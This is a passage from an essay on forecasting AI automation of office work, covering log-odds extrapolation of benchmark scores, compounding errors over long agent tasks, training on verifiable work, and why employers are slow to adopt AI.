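Still, the shape of the curve matters more than the dates. A forecaster who saw the 2.5% score and expected it to rise a few points a year would have guessed far too low. As the curve passes 50%, the score would be rising by about six points a month, and a forecaster who extended that pace might expect AI to finish the list in eight months. On the log-odds line, getting from 50% to 99% takes more than 18 months.

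Todd admits to the first mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and he thinks his forecasts improved once he corrected for this.

FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, suggests that the correction would have helped. The best score was 2% just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise to September 2026 gives about 70% in percentage points and about 90% in log-odds. The actual score was 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have got only 55% from the log-odds method, so even a log-odds forecast depends heavily on the starting point.

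Hard tasks alone also can't explain a very long delay. On the log-odds line, AI goes from completing half of the projects to nearly all of them in a year and a half. AI might even become able to do the hardest ones at about the same time, since an agent that could see shapes better would improve at floor plans, rings and animation. If full automation takes much longer than that, the cause is probably something the curve leaves out, such as work that isn't in the test.

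### Small errors over long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long job if any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

So a small gain per step can produce a large jump in a test score, and the agent can still be nowhere near dependable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest job it can finish with success rate s has

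H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% success rate, H is about 14 steps when p is 95% and 69 when p is 99%. Forecasters who saw accuracy per step creeping up might easily have missed what it would do to the length of job AI could finish.

METR's time horizons seemed at first to fit this picture. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that they were explained fairly well by a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Requiring an extra "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, would cut the length of task an agent could manage by a factor of ten. When horizons were doubling every seven months, each extra nine would have taken about two more years. At the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, it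 would take about one year.

But this assumes that agents never repair their mistakes, and they do. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that in 39% to 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks, the agent had made an error and then fixed it. Repairing three in ten mistakes would raise the agent's chance of success in the 20-step job from 36% to 49%, and repairing nine in ten would raise it to 90%.

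Current agents seem to fail most tasks once they make a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. One wrong step also made the next step at least 11 times more likely to be wrong. Programming agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway, because the software they were working on produced an error message. Agents doing other computer work more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

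*ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, found something similar. Most agents eventually recovered from errors that the simulation flagged, but they lost track of details when nothing prompted them. That is a problem for office work, where a wrong figure in a spreadsheet usually produces no error message.

Ord later abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. This would make them better at very long tasks than he had thought, but worse at short ones. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fits the new analysis because it found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three.

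*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curves can't establish whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. The agent fails 27.5% of the tasks in the first hour, but only about 20% of the remaining tasks in the second, because most of those are easy. The overall failure rate drops even though each task's hourly chance of failure stays the same. In Zhao's experiments, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the same opening steps, mostly because the longer jobs came with longer lists to read.

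The dispute greatly affects estimates of when AI will be dependable. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that one gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that difference amounts to about 16 months of progress.

Compounding therefore explains well why reliability lags behind capability, but it doesn't explain the freelance results. The Center for AI Safety found no drop in success on longer projects. Those failures had more to do with the kind of work than with its length.

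### Work that a computer can check

AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 40.7% to 94% in about nine months. The AI score on the freelance projects was 41.3% in November 2026, so if it rose at the same rate, AI would be doing nearly all of them by August 2027. The main reason to doubt this forecast is that a computer can check a maths answer, but no program can reliably tell whether a client would accept a bathroom design.

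This matters because companies train agents with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a person or program has to judge whether answers are right, millions of times. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in 2025 that the method judges a long chain of reasoning only by its result, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. People can often work out where they went wrong, so they need far fewer attempts.

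Scale Labs' results page showed this gap in autumn 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of programming in public software projects, while no model listed there had scored above 22% on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% on HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices missing information and asks a useful question. The tests differ in difficulty as well as in how easy they are to check, so training doesn't account for the whole gap, but the scores fall in the order this explanation predicts.

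It also accounts for the panels' errors better than the other explanations do. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, and the easiest rules to write are those a computer can apply. The panels were therefore mostly forecasting work that AI companies could most easily train on. Hong and colleagues add that companies sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark. In both cases, scores rise faster than the ability to do a job, so forecasters who judge progress by how AI performs in the office will underestimate the scores.

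But AI can learn to judge work that has no automatic check. People grade the freelance projects, and the best score more than doubled between July and November. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on mistakes people had marked by hand. Leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs, and Scout did much better, even in a scientific field it hadn't trained on. When Scout picked the best of several attempts by an agent, success on a test of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains on programming and biology were only two or three points. Judgement seems slower to train, but there's no sign that training it is impossible.

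### Why employers wait

Even a very capable AI can't automate office work until offices adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades because people and institutions can change only so fast, however quickly the models improve.

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. According to Understanding AI, electric motors went on sale in the 1880s but didn't become common in factories until the 1920s. Old factories ran every machine from one giant shaft attached to a steam engine. The main benefit of electricity was that each machine could have its own motor, but owners had to redesign their buildings to get it. A company that wants AI to do its accounts may similarly have to change who holds which files, who approves what, and who is responsible for mistakes.

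Checking is a more immediate obstacle. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's version takes two, and the person starts again from scratch whenever the AI's version isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds 15.8% of the time, using it takes 10.4 hours on average (2 + 0.842 × 10), so an employer has no reason to use it. At 41.3%, the average falls to 7.9 hours. Use could therefore stay near zero for years and then grow quickly, even if employers adopt AI as soon as it saves them time. People still spend those two hours on every job, which is why Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up a growing share of the working day.

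People who expect fast adoption reply that old companies don't have to change, because new ones can replace them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 464*. He expects companies with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy, because AI is gaining useful abilities faster than people are finding new things they do better than AI. Existing organizations can also adopt some AI without redesigning their offices, as Epoch AI did when its staff began giving basic charts to a model.

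Clark's argument is sound but incomplete, because a company without people still needs customers who trust it and someone who can be held legally liable. All 15 of Andon Labs' AI-run businesses lost money in their three-day trial, and successful companies without staff had not appeared in large numbers by the end of 2026.

AI adoption should be fastest in freelance work, since clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026, which found that demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by only about 7%. A freelancer's education, history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one, so AI may be changing what clients pay for before it replaces freelancers.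 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, so AI is also creating some freelance work.

In early 2026, though, the best AI could do only about 4% of the freelance projects, so clients had little to adopt, and the 7% doesn't show that they were slow. Slow adoption can explain why people use AI less than predicted, but Musk's prediction about computer work was failing because AI wasn't capable enough.

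### Salesmanship or a view from inside

AI company leaders have a financial reason to promise a lot. Karpathy thinks the need to raise money has pushed them into unrealistic claims about the pace of progress, and Musk gave his deadline while explaining how a company with little revenue could catch up with its rivals. Company leaders also know more than outsiders, because they see models months before release and watch their own engineers use them.

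Salesmanship is probably not the main cause of these errors. If it were, AI company leaders should have the worst record, but Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were the furthest off in the other direction. People also predict very early dates when they have no product to advertise. Simon had no AI company to promote in 1960, and Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was still 2028 in April 2025, after he had left OpenAI.

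Forecasters' inside knowledge explains more, including some of their errors. Amodei's claim about code was nearly right for some teams at Anthropic but badly wrong for programmers in general. People who work among engineers using the newest model, on tasks a computer can check, will see AI take over one task after another. It's natural for them to expect the same in a law firm next year, but lawyers lack most of the conditions that made this happen so quickly in programming.

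AI company leaders have both a motive to exaggerate and inside knowledge, so their public statements can't show which of these is behind their predictions. Private plans are better evidence, because a company that overestimates demand loses money. OpenAI's 2025 agent attracted far fewer users than the company had hoped, and it had to halve its forecast of revenue from agents. Investors also see such forecasts, so they are partly salesmanship, but they suggest that people inside the company believed much of what they said publicly.
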